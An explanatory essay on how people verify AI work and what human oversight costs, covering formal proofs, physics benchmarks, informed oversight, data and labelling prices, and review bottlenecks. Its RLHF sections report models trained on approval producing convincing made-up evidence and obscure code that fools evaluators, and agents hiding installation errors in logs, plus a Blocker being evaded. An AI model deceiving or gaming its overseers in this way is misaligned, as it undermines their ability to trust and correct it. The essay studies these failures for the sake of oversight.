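The theorem proved in Lean is sometimes different from the one the paper claims to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so.

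Lean also can't check whether people understand a proof. Mathematicians learned within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they had to wait longer to learn why. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide to the proof with the help of AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

### Choosing what to prove about software

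Formal proof can also deal with the problem of 10³⁸ inputs, because a proof can cover every input at once. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs rule out memory errors in single-threaded test programs for all inputs up to a certain size.

People chose each part of that claim. A program that runs several threads or receives a longer input could still crash. A program with no memory errors can also do the wrong thing, such as paying every employee twice. Somebody has to think of a property before anyone can prove it, so formal verification runs into the same difficulty as elicitation.

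The proof may also cover a model of the software rather than the software that people run. For example, Amazon Web Services has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then test whether the production code behaves the same way. Because the last step is testing rather than proof, the production code could still differ from the model on an input that nobody tried.

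### When the answer key is wrong

Outside formal proof, people usually check an answer by comparing it with one they trust. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, who were asked for problems with answers that were simple to verify but difficult to guess. Because the same formula can take many forms, the test compares numbers computed by the agents with the experts' numbers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at a total cost of $116.

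Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers went back to the experts about these problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected those errors, Astra's answers to these problems all turned out to be right.

The faulty answer key was still useful. Two people who make separate mistakes in a long calculation rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement is good evidence that both are right, and disagreement is a reason to check again. Some of the experts had used AI tools, however, so the two calculations were not always fully independent. Settling each disagreement also took an expert who could follow the calculation. If the researchers had trusted the key, they would have marked correct answers as wrong. Other benchmarks have had grading problems too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that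 expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations.

The mistakes also became harder to spot as the models got better. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions, the sort of error an expert in the area might notice immediately. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question.

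A correct number also does not show that the reasoning behind it is correct. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point about analytical arguments, and notes that the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. In research, other physicists often want to build on the argument itself.

Chandra and colleagues caution that their result covers only concrete calculations, which come late in research, after physicists have settled on a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, agents don't yet share physicists' taste in problems and tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting, although the researchers could not quantify this. An expert's judgement that a question is uninteresting can't be checked against an answer key, and it may take years to find out whether the expert was right.

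### When training makes judging harder

The physicists were experts and could take their time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people with less expertise who had only a few minutes to judge models trained to win approval.

In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who were paid more for correct verdicts. For each task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without being told which was which.

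They used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This crude grader agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

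| Training | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when judging a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

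Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazy. The outputs had changed. Before RLHF, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its made-up evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

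Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed graders, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. They then tested a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF models.

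The models in this study had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and current models are far more capable. A typical reader would need perhaps 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, but evaluators had only three, so they were judging an argument about a text they had mostly not read. They also had no help, such as a second AI arguing for the other answer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often today's models mislead people. The study does show that ordinary training on imperfect approval can make a model's mistakes harder to find, even if no one intends it.

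### When the agent knows more than the judge

A more capable judge would help, but ability alone is not enough. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it formally: an overseer B wants an agent A to choose actions y that are good according to some measure U(y), and gives each action a score B(y). Maximising the score amounts to maximising U if the score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict where the score is too high or too low. Arbital notes that this condition is difficult to meet even when B is smarter than A.

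Christiano has used plagiarism as an example of a flaw that an overseer can miss despite being more skilled than the agent. Suppose the overseer asks for an original story and the agent copies an obscure one. The overseer may be a much better writer, but can't catch the copying without having read the source, which the agent has. If copied stories score well, training will favour copying. Similarly, the head of purchasing may be a better negotiator than the contract agent, but the agent has read every message from the supplier, including the one that hinted at bankruptcy.

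One proposed solution is to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. LessWrong's *Informed oversight* points out that the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent thinks. One aid is the reasoning that models write out before answering, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming less informative.

The overseer could also reward the agent for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers adding a measure of how informative the explanation is to the overseer's evaluation and using the total as the agent's reward. This fails when a good explanation would lower the evaluation, as it would for the copied story, because the agent must then give up one part of its reward to get the other.

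Overseers may not need to know everything the agent knows. To approve a contract, the head of purchasing needs to know about the possible bankruptcy but can ignore most of the other messages. However, it is hard to know in advance which messages an overseer can ignore.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does when people see only part of an agent's work. In the paper's model, a person sees a record of the work, such as a log file, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the record that suggests the better outcome. RLHF then trains the agent to produce records that look good, which can go wrong in two ways.

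The first is deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes its work look better than it is. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave a childhood example in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. When his parents told him to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch. The second is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to show that it is working. Emmons's example is carrying the broom through the living room while his parents are trying to watch television there, so that they see him cleaning.

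Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. The following numbers are made up. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. The user gains 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, or 6 if the agent hides the error message, because the user then has to discover the problem later. Skipping the installation scores 0.

The agent first has to install CUDA, a package for graphics chips. A successful installation leaves a message in the log and is worth 10 points, a hidden failure is worth −6, and skipping the task is worth 0. When the log has no message about CUDA, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the task, so the user values that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 points. If the agent tries the installation, which succeeds half the time, and hides any errors, its real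 average is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 points, but the user sees an average of (10 − 0.6) / 2 = 4.7.

The agent then has to install NumPy, a mathematics package that leaves no message when it installs successfully. The agent can produce a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but reading it loses the user 2 points. The user thinks an empty log means success only 10% of the time, and so values an empty log at 1 point.

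| What the agent does | Real average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CUDA: install and hide errors | 2.0 | **4.7** |
| CUDA: skip | 0 | −0.6 |
| NumPy: install with a normal log | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| NumPy: install with a detailed log | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| NumPy: skip | 0 | 1.0 |

RLHF favours the rows in bold, although another action is better in both cases. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and producing the detailed log is an example of overjustification. More suspicion would help with CUDA, but only if the user believed that more than five in six empty logs conceal a failure. More trust would make things worse with NumPy. If the user thought more than 15% of empty logs meant success, the agent would look best by skipping the installation.

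Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is not really the best over one that is. The reasoning is short. For any policy,

how good it looks − how good it is = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so how good it looks minus how good it is must be larger than for the best policy. People must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Under the paper's definitions, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better and people overestimate it more, and overjustification if it is worse and people underestimate it less.

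The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that people judge sensibly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic, so real judges may do worse. The theorem does not quantify the loss or how often RLHF prefers the wrong policy. It also does not require the agent to intend to hide errors, and Emmons stresses that an agent could learn to do so purely by trial and error.

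Overjustification may sometimes be worthwhile. Filan suggested that someone who worries about what an AI is doing, or wants to design a better one, might welcome the extra information. An overseer could reasonably accept a slower agent in return for a log of its actions.

Developers could also take account of what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given information about what the person saw and how they interpreted it found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth case, where the agent could hide errors during an installation. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so developers can't infer from the person's choices how much they mind the difference.

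They also mention combining time-consuming judgements based on everything that happened with quicker ones based on a partial record. For the contract agent, somebody could read all the correspondence behind a few of the deals and only the signed contracts for the rest.

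## What human judgement costs in training and evaluation

Developers have to decide how much human review to pay for when they train and test a model. A company makes a similar decision about a deal, since reading all the correspondence behind it takes much longer than reading the signed contract. The cost of review depends on the reviewers' hourly rate and the number of hours they need, which can vary enormously even for a simple rule.

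### Why rare disasters cost so much to catch

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) estimated how much human time it takes to oversee an AI agent while it learns. They wanted agents to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe, an action the overseer would never accept. In Pong, for example, they counted moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over from the person.

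The Blocker needs to see enough catastrophes to recognise them, and the person has to sit through all the safe moments in between. The total human time is therefore

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

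The value of ρ was this low only because an untrained agent keeps trying the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. That is about 600 times as long for an equally simple rule, because the agent would hardly ever break it.

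Harder games have the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and it might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them. Agents in this game can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor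 of 20.

The person could leave after a few hours, but the Blocker had to keep running. An agent that was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never entirely stopped causing them, because it periodically forgot how bad they were. But the Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen before, including one that had learned from other training to seek out the forbidden zone, so for this one simple rule, a person had to provide oversight only once.

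Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to save human time, such as using agents that run into many catastrophes early on, or calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The second idea works only if the program that decides when to call never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe. Roboticists are still working on this problem. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a software agent decides when to interrupt a robot and what the robot should do instead, but a person can still take over.

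### What an hour of expert time costs

AI developers buy much of their human judgement from companies that recruit experts as contractors. In October 2026 recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists, and up to $120 to software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A few people earn as much as $1,000 an hour, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

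AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the rates that recruiting platforms advertise for AI training work. On 4 December 2026, the median for roles open to US residents was $90 an hour in mathematics and science. Rates depend heavily on the platform, though. For law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this gap may reflect different kinds of work listed under the same heading, and contractors may not earn the advertised rates.

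Developers also pay the companies that recruit experts. Mercor, one of the largest, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same documents, adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Developers therefore pay about $1.50 for every dollar an expert receives, so an expert who earns $90 an hour costs them about $135. If Mercor's contractors averaged $90 an hour, its revenue for the half-year paid for roughly 4.5 million hours of work, equivalent to about 4,500 people working full time for those six months.

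Demand has kept growing. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. The Information reports that Handshake, a graduate job site that moved into AI training, grew from an annual revenue rate of $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion.

Developers don't get full value from all of these hours. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes a team at the AI company Hugging Face that bought preference data for models it was training. The data arrived in weekly batches over six weeks, and the team hoped its model would improve by the fourth or fifth week. It wasn't ready to make good use of the early batches, so it spent the last weeks collecting judgements of outputs from models it had little confidence in. According to the article, developers probably waste millions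 of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

### What a training task costs

Developers increasingly pay people to write tasks rather than rate outputs. A reinforcement learning task consists of an instruction and a grader, and runs inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Once someone writes the task, a model can attempt it thousands of times with nobody watching.

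Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people who build, sell or buy these tasks. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments cost extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. A developer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use.

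Some of this money pays for checking the task. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and a second person may have to try solving it without seeing the answer to check. The grader also has to resist reward hacking, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". Developers also have to pay people to check the experts. Another founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer AI company asked how anyone can be sure that the contractors aren't just using language models.

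Running the tasks costs money too. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the calculation starts from a model that makes 64 attempts at each task and produces 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, this comes to

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per training run. If developers use each task in five runs, they spend $2,400 on computing for it. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to save money on the task itself, because a bad task wastes the computing.

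Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers agree. The general point seems right, but the figure is rough. When they made the calculation in August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, and 500,000 was a projection for the following year. The $15 was the price customers paid to use Grok 4, and running the model may cost much less. At half that price, the computing would cost $1,200 per task.

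At Mechanize's figure of $2,400, the human-made task costs between 8% and 83% as much as the computing used to run it. Automatic grading also costs money. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of a family of language models, reports that the grader accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost of reinforcement learning for the Pro model. The developers had given the grader more work because a plain pass or fail provided too little information about the quality of a solution.

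### Whether people cost more than computers

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare the total 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They estimate that the labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

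They also discuss two models whose developers published detailed training costs. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples. If each sample cost $100, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 samples. At the same price per sample, its data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

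The $100 is an assumption about what a person would charge, and Zhu and Kang don't report that either developer paid it. They point out that even if it is ten times too high, the data still costs more than the computing. But for MiniMax-M1, the two costs would be equal at $3.57 per sample, and a developer could easily pay less by reusing existing problems with known answers or having another model write them. The ratio can also be unusually high when the computing costs very little, as it did for SkyRL-SQL.

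The larger comparison has a different problem, which is that its two sides cover different ranges of work. The labelling companies' revenue includes everything developers bought from them in 2024, including data for experiments and abandoned models, while the computing costs include only the final runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, including trial runs made specifically to prepare for a final run. If other developers divided their spending in the same way, counting all research computing would lower the ratio of labelling revenue to computing costs from 3.1 to about 0.3.

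Later figures for single companies also show lower spending on human data than on computing. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the year from September 2025, according to a report that Barber and Denain cite, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research computing for 2025 at $4.1 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data in a single year and expected to spend less later, though that figure might include licensed text as well as human judgement.

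| Spending on data | Spending on computing | Data as a multiple of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling companies' 2024 revenue | Final runs of leading 2024 models | 3.1 |
| Labelling companies' 2024 revenue | All research computing, if final runs are a tenth of it | 0.3 |
| $1 billion that Anthropic discussed for environments | Anthropic's research computing in 2025 | 0.24 |

For a company that copies a known recipe, it is fair to compare data costs with the computing cost of the final training run alone, since the company doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. But the data costs should then include only the data the recipe needs. For a company at the frontier, the consistent comparison is between all its spending on data and all its spending on research computing, which is several times larger.

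Zhu and Kang expected labelling costs to rise faster than computing costs. They calculated that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3, and they attribute the difference largely to Mercor. The factor of 88 can't describe the whole market, because Mercor's annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, according to Sacra, while Zhu and Kang quote revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI alone. More recently, both kinds of spending have risen steeply. Mercor's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times its 2025 level. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about three times as much computing in 2026 as in 2025, and Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Those computing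 figures include the cost of serving customers, but nothing in them suggests that human data is coming to dominate the budget.

### Whether a small share of spending can still be a limit

Developers may still need human judgement even if they spend little on it. They might spend little because good judgement is cheap, or because they can't find more of it at the quality they need. Its importance depends on how much progress would slow if they bought less.

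One sceptic estimates that limiting each company to about $100 million a year for experts to label or make individual pieces of data would slow AI progress by less than 25%. The sceptic argues that companies spend much more on researchers and experiments, and that better training data has come mostly from research into how to make it, and from AI systems that help make it, rather than from more expert hours. For example, a researcher who finds a better way to filter a dataset may improve it without judging many individual examples. The sceptic also thinks labellers mainly contribute decent general judgement rather than knowledge the models lack, and that models' skills often transfer to fields where nobody bought labels.

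This is an informed guess that nobody has tested. The limit would also be a severe cut, since Mercor alone received about $560 million from makers of foundation models in six months and has many competitors. If progress slowed by the full 25%, three years of progress would take four, so human data could still matter quite a lot under this estimate.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed are closer to the market, although many of them sell into it, and they describe quality as the bottleneck. One founder said the company could earn more if it could write tasks faster at the standard its customers require. This suggests that extra money would not immediately buy much more good judgement. The sceptic could still be right if developers can get most of what they need from better methods and AI systems.

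### Whether computing can make up for worse judgement

Some theoretical work predicts that developers can compensate for a careless grader by training for longer, because random grading errors slow a model's learning but don't change what it eventually learns. If so, developers could spend less on human checking and more on chips.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction on two small language models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a model made 8, 16 or 32 attempts, a program marked them right or wrong, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. The researchers deliberately flipped some of the marks, so that some correct answers failed (false negatives)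 and some wrong answers passed (false positives), at rates between 0 and 50%. They then measured each model's accuracy with a perfect grader.

The researchers tried 108 combinations on each model and fitted a formula to the results. For the larger model, doubling the number of attempts added about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. When the grader misjudges 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the formula gives an accuracy about 18 points lower than with a perfect grader. Going from 8 attempts to 32 recovers about 7 of those points. Recovering all 18 would take about 36 times as much computing, if the trend continued that far.

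In a smaller set of runs, Mitsuhashi and colleagues used between 4 and 64 attempts. The larger model did better with 64 attempts and a grader that was wrong 30% of the time than with 4 attempts and a perfect grader. More computing made up for bad grading in this case, but it took 16 times as many attempts. The researchers conclude that computing and accurate grading are not interchangeable and that developers should improve the grader first, especially by reducing false negatives.

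The advice about false negatives rests on weaker evidence. The researchers ran each combination only once, and their formula gives odd predictions when there are few errors. It predicts the best results when the grader passes about 30% of wrong answers, a prediction they say readers should interpret carefully. It also predicts that failing 30% of correct answers, with no other errors, would raise accuracy by almost 8 points, even though they conclude that false negatives always hurt.

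Developers may also be able to get more out of imperfect grading by changing the training method. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) trained a small model on questions about company finances, 20% of which had wrong answers. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points with one training method, but by less than one point with a version that committed less quickly to the training answers. Even with the wrong answers, that version was more accurate than the first method trained on clean data, and it required no extra human labels.

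Another option is to choose which examples people check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own answers when they are probably safe to use, and on true answers for other examples. Several alternatives collapsed during training because the model was learning from its own mistakes. This method remained stable and performed fairly close to a model that had true answers for every example.

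All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and the two that deliberately added errors added them at random. If a grader keeps making the same kind of mistake, more computing makes the model better at exploiting that mistake. A company can't assume that its reviewers' mistakes will average out on the supplier contracts, where nobody has an answer key.

### A budget for the contract agent

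The following budget is for an agent that renegotiates 20,000 supplier contracts a year, which is about the number of Walmart suppliers that had signed standard terms. The training prices come from the interviews above, and the other figures are assumptions. The developer buys one realistic simulation of a purchasing department for $300,000 and 1,000 training tasks at $1,000 each. The company that uses the agent spends 100 hours deciding on its priorities and limits. A buyer then needs half an hour to read each finished contract. Managers' and buyers' time costs $100 an hour.

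| Human judgement | How often the cost recurs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated purchasing department | Once per model | $300,000 |
| 1,000 training tasks | Once per model | $1,000,000 |
| 100 hours of setting priorities and limits | Once per company, until they change | $10,000 |
| Reading 20,000 contracts | Every year | $1,000,000 |

The computing for the training tasks would cost another $2.4 million at Mechanize's rate. If only one company used the agent, the one-off and per-task costs of human judgement would be similar in the first year. But a developer that sold the agent to 100 companies could recover its $1.3 million by charging each $13,000. Each company's human costs for the first year would then be about $1,023,000, 98% of it for reading contracts.

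The company could read a random 5% of the contracts for $50,000. If it also wanted buyers to go through the correspondence behind those deals, at three hours per deal, it would pay $300,000. Different assumptions would give different totals, but the reading costs, unlike the training costs, don't shrink with every new customer.

Mercor apparently expects companies that use AI to spend more on this kind of work. It forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more from start-ups and large companies than from the makers of foundation models, 茄子 reports. Mercor made the forecast while raising money, so it had reason to be optimistic.

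### What safety oversight costs

Nearly all of these prices are for work meant to make models more capable. Developers buy a spreadsheet task mainly because they want a model that is good at spreadsheets. A grader that resists cheating also makes the model safer, but the invoice doesn't list that part of the price separately.

Figures for safety alone are scarce. Epoch AI divides company spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for oversight. On AITraining.jobs, the median rate for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. Platform medians ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. These rates don't show how many hours developers buy.

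The number of hours can greatly change the cost of human judgement. At $90 an hour, the formula from *Trial without Error* puts the cost of teaching the Blocker the rule about the Pong paddle at about $400 with an agent that often breaks the rule and about $240,000 with one that rarely does.

Suppose one in 2,000 of the contract agent's contracts would ruin a supplier the company depends on. There would be ten of these a year, and a buyer who read a random 5% of contracts would come across one about every two years. To collect 120 examples for training a program to catch them, buyers would have to read 240,000 contracts. The reading would cost $12 million, and the agent would take twelve years to produce that many contracts. A ruinous contract is also much harder to recognise than a paddle near the bottom of a screen, so 120 examples might not be enough.

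The company could instead pay experts to invent 120 ruinous contracts at $1,000 each, for a total of $120,000, a hundredth as much. But the program would learn only the ways of ruining a supplier that the experts had thought of, and buyers would still have to read real contracts to find the others.

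## How limited checking time caps the work AI can usefully do

Reading contracts takes time as well as money. Once an AI system produces work faster than people can check it, the speed of checking limits how fast the work can be completed.

### The 1/c cap

Suppose a job used to take a person one hour, and checking an AI's version takes a fraction c of that hour. Even if the AI works instantly and for free, a person who checks everything still spends c hours per job. That person can therefore finish at most

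1/c

times as many jobs as before. If checking takes a quarter of the old time, the limit is fourfold, and a faster AI won't raise it. Computer scientists call the general version Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole.

The actual gain is usually smaller, because people also write instructions and repair bad work. If instructions take a fraction a of the old time, checking takes a fraction c, and a person has to redo a fraction e of the jobs from scratch, the speed-up is 1/(a + c + e). With a = 0.05, c = 0.25 and e = 0.1, it is 2.5. Ruling out security flaws in a program can take longer than writing the program, in which case c is greater than one and full checking leaves no speed-up.

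People can also raise the cap by checking only a sample of the jobs. If they check a fraction f, the cap rises to 1/(fc). Checking one job in ten, at a quarter of the old time each, allows up to forty times the old output but leaves nine jobs in ten unchecked.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Ten reviewers who each work six hours a day and spend 20 minutes on each item can check 180 items a day. If AI agents produce 2,000 items a day, the reviewers can check 9% of them. The other 1,820 add to a backlog that reaches 9,100 items after a five-day week, which would take the reviewers about ten weeks to clear. Keeping up would require 112 reviewers, or the original ten would have to spend 108 seconds on each item instead of 20 minutes.

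Something similar happened at the software company Assembled. According to *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), after the company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote more code and proposed more changes, but merged only slightly more of them into its software. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and merges reached 2.4 times their level before the agents. Merges of large changes reached 3.5 times their earlier level, although the automated reviewer generally didn't approve those. Presumably people had more time to review large changes once they no longer had to read the small ones.

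### An economic model of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea to a whole economy. They arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from easiest to hardest to automate. The cost to automate task i is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify the task is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the wage, t(i) is how long the results take to show, and S is the stock of human experience. Firms use agents when c_A is below the wage, and people verify the work when c_H is below B, the most that a firm will pay for verification. This gives four zones.

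| | Verifying is affordable | Verifying costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are cheaper than people** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **People are cheaper than agents** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the fraction of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the fraction that people can afford to verify. Suppose people can afford to verify the 40% of tasks that are easiest to automate, and agents can affordably do 30% of tasks. People can then verify everything the agents do. If K quadruples, agents can do every task, but people can still verify only 40%, so the gap rises from −10 to 60 percentage points.

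The gap can be a poor guide to risk. If agents can do half of all tasks and people can verify only the other half, the gap is zero, yet people can't verify any of the agents' work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from tasks that agents do and people can't feasibly verify. They still use the gap in their equation for how far AI systems drift from human intentions, because they expect the gap and this risk to rise together when automation grows faster than verification.

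### What the model proves and what it assumes

Some of the model's results follow from its equations. As K grows, agents eventually become cheaper than people at every task. The verifiable share can't exceed the share of tasks people can afford to verify.

But verification falls behind only because K appears in the formula for the cost of doing work and not in the formula for the cost of verifying it. More computing therefore lowers the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. Catalini and colleagues assume this about human time and slow feedback; they don't derive it from the model. They do allow better tools to shorten feedback or make reviewers more effective, but they treat these tools as separate investments. If the tools improved as fast as K, the gap wouldn't have to widen.

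They also define verification as checking that only people can do. Once a program can carry out a check, as a unit test does, they count that check as execution. Lean's check of the 17-million-line Riemann proof would therefore be execution, and only work such as deciding whether the formal statement meant the right thing would count as verification. The definition doesn't determine how much verification there is.

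Unlike the c in 1/c, the verification burden in the formula also rises with how long a mistake can stay hidden, since the reviewer is answerable for the outcome all that time. A director might read a ten-year strategy in an afternoon, but the formula would still assign it a very high verification burden.

Catalini and colleagues write that verification "strictly" caps the economic value of AI work, but their production equations don't contain a strict cap. The agents' productive contribution is the verifiable share multiplied by the total amount of agent labour. If the share stays at 40% and agent labour doubles, the verified work doubles too, with no extra hours of reviewing. Human time does slow growth down, because effective labour is

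(human verification capacity)^(1 − α) × (measurable work)^α

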